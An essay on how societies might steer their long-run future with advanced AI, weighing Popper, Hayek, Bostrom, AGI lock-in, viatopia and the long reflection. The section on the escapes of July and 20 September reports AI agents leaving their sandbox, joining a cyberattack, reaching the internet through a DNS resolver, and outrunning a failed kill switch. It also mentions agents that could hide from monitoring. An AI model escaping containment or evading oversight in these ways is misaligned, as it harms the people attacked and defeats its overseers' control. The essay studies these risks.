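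Few people in the dispute seem to want a handover for its own sake. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society. He said people share it because they feel it is "inevitable", not because they think it is good. Scott Alexander is more positive about the ideal case. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports that he wrote that people with a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence should simply tell it, "Please arrange the universe as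 you see fit."

In discussing Plato, Popper objected to rule by the wise because it means "claiming power on the basis of one's superior intellectual gifts". Greater intelligence is a good reason to trust somebody about means, but a much weaker one to let them choose the ends. Statistics can show that a machine drives a car better than a person does because almost everybody agrees that crashes are bad, but no statistic could show that restoring Earth is better than settling space, however intelligent the AI that calculated it.

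Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is therefore roughly right, but it will be hard to maintain. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to allocate a donated kidney. One patient is 25 and would gain thirty years of life, and another is 60 and has waited eight years. The AI cannot choose between them without deciding how much waiting should count, even though the hospital may think it has delegated a medical task. If officials delegate thousands of such tasks without settling the values first, an AI could end up governing although nobody voted to let it. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post by an AI safety researcher, argues that a model's personality, however good, is "never a substitute for our democratic process".

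Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he thinks no AI company has a workable alternative apart from not building superintelligence at all. Popper and Hayek give reasons to think such a handover would be illegitimate, but those reasons may not be enough to prevent it if governments and companies that let AI decide everything outcompete those that wait for human approval.

### Power that nobody elected

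Keeping decisions away from a central authority doesn't guarantee that ordinary people will make them. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a millionaire who employs you has much less power over you than the lowest official who can use the coercive power of the state. That is often true where there are other employers, but less so in a town with a single mine whose owner also owns the houses. AI might make the whole world more like that town. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. If everyone, including the government, depended on the owners' machines, the owners could hold power without seizing the government.

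Popper answered this with what he called the paradox of freedom. If the state lets everybody do as they like, the strong are free to bully the weak, who then lose their freedom. The law therefore has to limit each person's freedom to protect everybody's. In *The Open Society* he applied this to money as well as violence, because a person who would otherwise starve may accept terms that amount to servitude. He concluded that "unrestrained capitalism" had to give way to "economic interventionism". A minimum income helps because somebody who can afford to refuse a bad offer is harder to dominate. It would not be enough against a company that controlled the only AI good enough to run a hospital or a bank.

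Governments would then have to regulate the company or break it up, which brings back the danger Hayek described. Popper also warned that freedom will be lost if people plan too much and give the state too much power. A government strong enough to control the leading AI company could also use the company's AI to control its citizens. Ball reaches a similar position from the opposite concern, that if power were scattered as widely as possible, any malicious individual might be able to kill thousands of people. He wants a balance in which no person, company or government can dominate the rest, and he would keep collective controls as narrow as possible.

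Popper's preference for general laws over official discretion suggests how a state might intervene without gaining too much power. Parliament could require every large AI supplier to serve all lawful customers on published terms. If officials instead decided case by case who may use the best AI, they could quietly cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. Under a general law, a newspaper that was refused service could sue the supplier.

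## What trial and error needs in order to work

Popper and Hayek thought people could learn from mistakes but didn't expect anyone to avoid making them. Piecemeal reform and market competition work only if people can still change course after a mistake. People also need to have tried more than one approach, so that they have something to compare the mistake with. Advanced AI could make both conditions harder to meet.

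### A 1 per cent chance, a hundred times

Suppose a civilization keeps trying out powerful new technologies, and each trial independently has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. Making each trial ten times safer mostly delays ruin. At 0.1 per cent a trial, the chance of ruin is only about 10 per cent after 100 trials, but it reaches about 63 per cent after 1,000.

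To survive indefinitely, the civilization has to keep reducing the risk. If the first trial has a 1 per cent chance of ruin and each later one is 5 per cent less risky than the one before, the total chance of ruin levels off at about 18 per cent. Airlines have achieved this kind of improvement largely by studying crashes. A civilization can't study its own destruction, so it has to learn from near misses and smaller accidents, which may be rare.

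The 63 per cent figure assumes that the risk in each trial is independent of the others, which is often wrong. In 1946, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, physicists concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that they were mistaken. Testing 100 similar bombs would then have carried a total risk of about 1 per cent, because the nitrogen would have burned the first time or never. The total risk therefore depends more on how many new kinds of thing people try than on how many times they try each one.

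A good record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each trial carried a 1 per cent chance of ruin, a civilization would still have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them, and its people might then conclude that the trials were safe.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted disasters by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession is local and endurable, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but still endurable. An existential risk is global and final, because it would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom argued that people's attitudes to danger come from trial and error with hazards such as car accidents, influenza, Chernobyl and the two world wars. Humanity as a whole recovered from all of these. In 2013 he concluded that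 people have to act before the first existential failure, because nobody can learn from one afterward.

Popper had a partial answer to Bostrom's argument, though he gave it in another context. He liked to say that scientists let their theories die in their place. If physicists had calculated before the first nuclear test that the atmosphere would burn, they could have given up the bomb without anybody getting hurt. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to this part of Popper's method, because criticism can begin before a trial does.

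But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had thought that one of the two lithium isotopes in it would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium and not nitrogen. Where a mistake would be final, the calculation has to be right the first time, and Popper never thought criticism could guarantee that.

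In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" (quoted in Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). Popper would have agreed that the decisions should be small, but his method depends on being able to get some of them wrong.

AI could also leave less time for learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In its example, the last hundred years happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed, and parliaments would probably keep the same timetables, so "slow trial and error" would no longer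 be possible for many decisions.

AI could also speed up some of the checking, especially where researchers can use calculation or simulation, but it can't speed up all of it. Manufacturers began putting CFCs in refrigerators around 1930, and chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these gases destroy ozone. If invention sped up tenfold, a 44-year delay would allow more than 400 years' worth of other inventions before anyone noticed the problem with the first.

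### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than good policy.

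Bostrom's main example begins with Rutherford's "moonshine" speech of 1933, which annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Sooner or later somebody would have published the method, and people would have started destroying cities.

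The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world is in that condition if it has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
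2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global income that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold far short of extinction because a loss on that scale is bad enough to make people reconsider their objections to surveillance or world government. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

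Ordinary policing would not be enough if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. To limit the loss to one city, police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent.

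Robin Hanson doubted the premise in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had heard many people warn that guns, germs and hacking were letting small groups do more and more damage, but he had never seen data showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried about basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases, which lawyers warn against with the saying that bad cases make bad law. Hanson's request for data is a reasonable response to any claim that the danger is already growing. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because the statistics would look reassuring until the discovery that made nuclear weapons easy to build.

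Nielsen expects people to eventually find what he calls "recipes for ruin". He asks how vulnerable the world is, because that changes over time, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could do enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at great expense, and he thinks biotechnology now brings world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. Vulnerability also depends on institutions. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including fire-resistant materials and alarms, and did not need to ban matches. Many inventions that look like black balls may be grey ones for a society that prepares, though preparation takes time and someone has to see the need.

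### Prevention as an experiment

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect the world against black balls in general. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing mass destruction, and some global institution would need to be able to stop any state. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings in real time and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He adds that governments might need to build it before they knew what it was for, because a dangerous discovery could give only hours or days of warning.

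He does not recommend building it. He says the paper leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that these might outweigh the arguments for them. But he does say that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, the regime "might never allow experiments with alternatives".

That concession is very close to Popper's case against remaking a whole society at once. A system of global prevention would itself be a trial, probably the largest ever, with no other world to compare it with. It could also end in permanent tyranny. Suppose the world now has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends civilization, or about 39 per cent over a century. A global authority cuts this to 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. If the authority also has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming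 a permanent tyranny, the combined risk over a century is about 45 per cent, which is higher than the risk without it. In this example, the authority is worth having only if the yearly chance of tyranny stays below 0.4 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of either catastrophe or tyranny, and neither can be measured by trial and error.

This doesn't refute Bostrom, because doing nothing is also a trial. It does favour the narrower measures he also lists. One is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't each need their own machine. If that slowed medical research too much, governments could change the rule within a year or two. But as Bostrom points out, such measures protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

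### Regimes that could outlast every challenge

Until now, tyrannies have been unlikely to last indefinitely because even small risks of collapse accumulate. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would remove the causes of such falls. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

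Their argument has three steps:

1. Digital systems can preserve a detailed description of an institution's values almost perfectly.
2. AI can carry out those values competently and go on interpreting them as the founders would have wished.
3. An institution with these advantages, if it were powerful enough, could prevent anything from disrupting it.

The first step relies on a standard technique in computing. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its founding document, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a given year. If the regime compares the copies every year and keeps the majority version, it loses the text only when at least two are damaged, about a 0.03 per cent chance each year. More copies can make that chance as small as the regime likes. Human institutions have nothing similar, because the judges and officials who apply old rules reinterpret them and eventually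 retire.

Finnveden and colleagues support the third step by reviewing what has brought down institutions before, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. AI systems do not age, so they could keep carrying out a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If they also served as police and soldiers, they could prevent a rebellion. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

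The argument is weakest on technological and social change, at least if Popper was right that nobody can foresee new knowledge. A regime that allows research may make a discovery that its founders' values do not cover or that helps its opponents. If it stops research to avoid this, it may never learn how to prevent some natural disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that a regime could last trillions of years. They are much less comforting over shorter periods, because even a regime that lasted 5,000 years would long outlive everyone who made the original mistake or first suffered from it, and they could no longer correct it.

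A locked-in society might have excellent values, and Finnveden and colleagues separate the question of whether lock-in would be desirable from whether it is feasible. But many people in the eighteenth century thought slavery was acceptable, and if they had been able to lock in their values, they would presumably have considered the lock-in a success.

### The escape of 20 September

AI companies are already having to learn by trial and error. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and in August announced better security. On 20 September another agent escaped. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent was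 working on an information-search task when it found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the fix.

In some respects this is trial and error at its best. The known harm from the September escape was small. OpenAI published a technical report within a week, halted work that was presumably very valuable to it, and then changed its methods. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

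But the error was only just caught in time. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI learned from the mistake, but in those two and a half hours the model could have done something more harmful than consulting a chatbot.

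The episode provides little evidence about dangers that could end civilization. OpenAI could learn from it because the agent did little damage and did not evade the monitoring. An agent that was able to hide would not have appeared in the report. Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so even the extent of that weekend's problems was unclear. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent a month fixing the causes of the July one, which suggests that a developer can correct one gap and still know little about how many others remain.

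Safety cases make sense when mistakes are too serious to risk, but they also depend on experience. Engineers can argue convincingly that a new airliner is safe because they know how hundreds of earlier ones failed. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to be as rigorous about AI models, whose behaviour becomes more complex at each new level of capability.

### Thirty-nine runs out of forty

Surviving a mistake is little use to people who have nothing else to try. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published an experiment that suggests how much alternatives can matter. They used an evolutionary algorithm to improve small simulated robots in a maze. Each robot drove for a fixed time, then the algorithm selected some robots to copy and made random changes to the copies. One version favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, measured by straight-line distance.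 Another ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had ended up.

On the harder of two mazes, favouring robots that ended up near the exit produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, which was no better than choosing robots at random, which succeeded in 4. Favouring robots that ended up somewhere new succeeded in 39.

The maze had dead ends that came close to the exit. The algorithm that rewarded closeness to the exit kept copying robots that drove into them, although the real route first led away from the exit. The search for novelty soon ran out of new places to reach in the dead ends, so it started to favour robots that went elsewhere. A reformer who rejects any change that makes things worse at first can get stuck in the same way as the first algorithm, but the maze experiment suggests a way out that doesn't require anyone to know in advance where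 the best outcome lies.

But straight-line distance was a bad measure of progress. If Lehman and Stanley had measured distance along the corridors, aiming for the exit would probably have worked well. The result therefore applies to people whose measure of progress is misleading, and does not show that goals are useless. A government that wants fewer deaths from measles can count them. Somebody who wants civilization to flourish in three hundred years has no such number and may well be heading for a dead end, so the maze is a better analogy for steering a civilization than for most ordinary policy.

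The analogy is poor in other ways too. A run could use up to 250,000 robots, and it did not matter how many got stuck. But when the Khmer Rouge tried something new by abolishing money and emptying Cambodia's cities, well over a million people died. Lehman and Stanley could also tell whether a robot had succeeded, whereas people disagree about which societies have. And when they opened up the maze so that robots could wander off indefinitely, the search for novelty almost always failed, because robots could keep finding new places without getting any closer to the goal. Variety helps a society only if people can also limit the options and reject the bad ones.

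### Silicon Valley and Zelenograd

History offers better, though less tidy, evidence about societies. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central coordination works well when a country is catching up and badly when nobody knows what to do next. The Soviet Union built Zelenograd to rival Silicon Valley. It had plenty of talented scientists, but officials in Moscow directed their work. In California, engineers moved between start-ups, and many companies tried different things at once.

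Japan is a more interesting case because it was a market economy. Its car makers worked so closely with their suppliers that by 1980 their workers were 17 per cent more productive than American car workers. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving how companies made things, while American companies concentrated on new products. When software became more important than hardware in the 1990s, Frey argues, these ties made it hard for new companies to enter the market. In the United States, the government had forced IBM to sell software separately from its machines and broken up the telephone company AT&T, so no single company could decide what others could try.

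Other differences between the countries could explain these results. Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, which would have hurt its companies however they dealt with suppliers. Frey's comparison within the United States controls for more of these differences. Silicon Valley overtook the cluster of computer companies along Route 128 in Massachusetts, which had much the same national laws but larger and more hierarchical firms. These examples make it fairly likely that variety helps at the frontier. They also suggest that governments can protect variety, since the American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T were deliberate interventions that did not prescribe what anybody should invent.

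### Whether AI makes people think alike

Frey fears that AI will reduce this kind of exploration. He says a language model trained in 1633 would have insisted that the Earth was the centre of the universe. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that view of language models. But models could still lead millions of people to the same new idea, and researchers have begun to measure whether this happens.

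In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The models came from different companies, so having many AI companies does not guarantee many points of view.

People who use these models can end up with similar ideas too. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which some people brainstormed with ChatGPT and others used a search engine or worked unaided. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, which was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100 per cent in the group without AI. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The effect was large, but each person worked alone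 on a small task for a few minutes, with an older model.

In a January 2026 paper in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found a much smaller effect in actual science. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million research papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6 per cent narrower, and papers that built on the same earlier work cited one another 22 per cent less. The study was observational, and scientists may choose both AI and popular topics because both require a lot of data. Most of the papers also predate today's chatbots. The study is still the best evidence that a tool can help each scientist while slightly narrowing what science explores.

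A small narrowing of opinion could grow if models learn from people who have learned from models. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one view and 40 per cent another. A model trained on their writing exaggerates the majority by squaring the odds, from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, so it gives the majority view 69 per cent of the time. Each year a fifth of people take their view from the model, and the company then retrains it, which compounds the exaggeration. After ten years, about 86 per cent of people hold the majority view, although nobody has offered a new argument for it. If the model had reported the views in their true proportions, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40 despite the retraining.

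Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. When they simulated it with language models, the group converged on shared beliefs, including false ones. They also examined a large public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found that the variety of concepts in them fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis but is far from proving it, because a new version may attract different users or lead the same people to use it for different tasks. Someone who asks about fewer topics also has not necessarily changed their opinions.

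Some studies find that AI can increase variety. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people in over 40 countries examples of unusual uses for everyday objects, then asked them to think of their own. Each person's ideas could become examples for later participants in the same condition. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, and did so faster, than when all of them came from people, but the individual ideas were no more creative. These participants read the AI's ideas alongside other people's and then came up with their own, whereas those studied by Meincke and colleagues could have ChatGPT come up with ideas for them.

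In an earlier experiment, people given plot ideas by an AI model wrote short stories that were better but more alike. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) repeated the experiment with plots from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, plots from the same persona scored 0.92 on average, while plots from different personas scored 0.20. People who used the personas' plots wrote stories as varied as those written without AI.

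AI seems to narrow people's ideas when everyone asks the same model in the same way and accepts the answer, and companies could do a good deal to prevent that. None of these studies lasted long enough, or dealt with serious enough matters, to show how AI will affect the variety of laws, religions or ways of life.

### Mistakes that stay put and mistakes that spread

The need to survive mistakes seems to conflict with the need for alternatives, because more trials mean both more discoveries and more chances of disaster. Which matters more depends largely on whether a failure spreads. Suppose there are ten independent societies, each with a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake this century. If each mistake destroys only the society that makes it, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion, and the survivors can learn from those that failed. If any one mistake destroys everybody,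 that chance is about 65 per cent. A single world society has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in either case.

Irreversible dangers that spread are therefore a good reason for some deliberate steering. A country that designs its schools badly mostly harms its own children, but one that lets an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI escape may harm everyone, so the other nine societies can reasonably insist on a common limit. For everything else, irreversibility is a reason against a common course. If all ten societies adopt the same schools, economy and values, they face the same 10 per cent risk as a single society, and no other society is left to show them what they got wrong. They could also end up in that position unintentionally. If all ten governments take advice from the same AI model, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the chance that they all fail together could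 rise from one in ten billion to much closer to one in ten.

Common limits also have to remain open to correction, which is hard to arrange. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it, and any member can still leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A limit on something as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary glass-and-battery bomb could not include such an exit. It would be safer if a large majority of members could change the limit after a public review at fixed intervals, but no single member could leave at will. A determined majority could still keep a bad rule for a long time, so there should be as few of these limits as possible.

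## Proposals to steer without a fixed destination

Several writers accept much of the case against blueprints but still want to influence civilization's long-run course. They would protect people's ability to choose later instead of choosing for them now. Four questions help compare their proposals: does the proposal fix an end state, could people reverse it, whose knowledge does it use, and who could stop it?

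### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything) while almost nobody has described what should come afterwards. He proposes viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. He prefers this to a utopia because past utopias "look quite dystopian to us now" and ours would probably look just as bad to our descendants. People lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to go, and MacAskill thinks a civilization can do something similar.

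To work out what the higher ground would be, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things like health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that a society has primary goods too, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds some conditions that would help a society to steer:

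- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments tend to win public debates in the long run.
- Collective decisions help people to get what they value.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some of the items conflict. Research on how viruses spread adds to scientific knowledge but may make a catastrophe more likely. Arrangements that are hard to overturn close off some of the futures that the first condition is supposed to keep possible. So people in a viatopia would still have to decide which conditions matter most.

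MacAskill similarly argues that Popper's piecemeal engineering won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need a way to rank them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

But Popper's method allows ranking. He told reformers to look for "the greatest and most urgent evils", which requires comparing evils. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner would save 10 million people from disease, while waiting a year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. Waiting would save more of those people on average if it reduced that chance by more than 0.125 percentage points. A follower of Popper can do this calculation as well as MacAskill can, but neither knows whether the real reduction would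 be 0.01 points or 5.

The two approaches are probably most likely to recommend different actions when a decision has no victims yet. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought suggests delaying decisions about how to govern space. Nobody is suffering today from a bad rule about who owns other star systems, so the question would rank near the bottom of a list of urgent evils, even though the first rule might be very hard to change. MacAskill's approach would take up the question now. In most other cases, the two approaches differ less than MacAskill suggests. Popper thought the central question of politics was how to organize institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, and an answer to that would help people whatever future they wanted.

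Other readers objected to the word "we". One of them wrote on Forethought's newsletter that if "we" were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, it would have happened already, and that hoping for consensus is itself utopian. This is a good objection to any version of viatopia that needs everybody to agree, but people can agree to prevent a war without agreeing on much else. Another reader suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which no generation treats its answer as final. That would be an open-ended trajectory, a course of development with no fixed end state, on which new aims and ways of life can keep appearing. MacAskill's definition is less open, since it assumes that some futures are nearly best and that a society can be on track for one. People can check whether wars are becoming rarer, but it is hard to see how they could observe that they were off track for a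 future they can't yet describe.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed one kind of viatopia, called the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilization lasts a billion years, that is like a person spending seven hours of an eighty-year life choosing a career.

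MacAskill wanted so much time because sincere and intelligent people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and MacAskill expects we are making equally serious mistakes. He also thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. AI systems could offer arguments, but people would judge those arguments, at least at first.

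Robin Hanson attacked the idea of a long reflection in a post, Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. His argument, which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length, starts from how ordinary irreversible change is. Many small choices by different people tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to something very hard to undo. For example, American cities came to depend on cars because people bought cars, governments built roads, and developers put houses where only drivers could reach them, without anyone deciding in 1910 that this should happen.

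Hanson argued that preventing all such changes for centuries would require much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, amounting to a world government. He added that people would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal, and that a small group could prolong the reflection forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

The rules for ending the reflection are hard to set. If 100 countries all have to agree, and each independently has a 97 per cent chance of agreeing when the time comes, the chance that they all agree is only about 5 per cent. But if ending it is easy, the reflection could end too early. If people vote every ten years on whether to stop, even a 1 per cent chance each time that they stop out of impatience will almost certainly end the reflection long before 10,000 years are up.

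A defender replied to Hanson that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The answer was that, given unlimited resources, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible in that sense. Another participant pointed out that the boundary might look strange in practice, since doctors could treat Alzheimer's disease, but for thousands of years nobody could use a treatment that let people live past 120.

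Ord now describes a looser version of the long reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai argued that time to think isn't enough, because people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status. Dai still hoped that humanity could continue its slow and rather mysterious moral progress, provided nobody gained the power to derail it. Ord replied that this was almost exactly how he saw the long reflection. He wants to continue a messy process that runs through politics, religion and civil society as well as philosophy. He is wary of formalizing it because a formal process could get stuck.

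Hanson's objection is much weaker against Ord's version, since cities could go on changing while people argued. But Ord's version still requires that someone has reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and that nobody can end the process by seizing control.

### Nozick's many communities

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher best known for defending a minimal state, doubted that people would ever converge on one way of life. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner and Gandhi, among others, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people may found any kind of community but may not force others to join. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members could leave.

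Nozick distinguished between designing a good society and filtering out bad ones. A designer has to know what a good society looks like. In a filtering process, people try different communities, leave the ones they dislike and copy the ones that work, so they only need to recognize a bad community once they live in it. Popper would have liked the comparisons between communities, and Hayek would have liked the use of knowledge that nobody has to report. Filtering also doesn't fix an end state, because new communities can keep appearing.

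But people must actually be able to leave. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them, and their departure was clear evidence that they disliked living there. Nozick therefore needed a state above the communities to protect the right to leave.

He also admitted that children were a difficult problem, because they don't choose where they grow up and somebody has to make sure they know about the alternatives. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The decision protected an unusual community, but it probably made it harder for some of its children to live anywhere else. A state that required more schooling would protect the children's right to leave, but it would also make communities a little more alike.

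Leaving a community does not protect people from harms that cross borders, such as an engineered virus. Nozick's state could punish those responsible, but punishment would come too late if the disaster were large enough.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to deal with such dangers without a strong central authority. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposed speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters, faster vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people check what they read. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. Switzerland's mountains have long made it easier for a small country to govern itself, and Buterin hopes that good defensive technology could do the same for people elsewhere.

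Imperfect defences can work well together. Suppose everyone who catches a new virus infects three other people. Air filters halve that to 1.5, and quickly vaccinating some people cuts it by another 40 per cent, to 0.9. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out, although neither measure would have stopped it alone. These defences work without anyone finding the person who released the virus, whereas the police in Bostrom's example had to stop nearly every would-be attacker.

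Many people can contribute to this kind of defence, so it makes good use of scattered knowledge. But it is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner fix them, but it also helps criminals exploit them. Some attacks may also have no affordable defence, as with the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think many of the strategies they favour could count as d/acc, but they describe d/acc as a set of strategies, not as a view about who or what will end up shaping history.

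In January 2025 Buterin conceded that defence might not come soon enough. As a fallback, he suggested building the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all the others, so they couldn't use the system to favour particular users. The safeguard is clever, but it requires much more central control than leaving everything to scattered inventors.

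### Limits that loosen in stages

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI companies could make superintelligence relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

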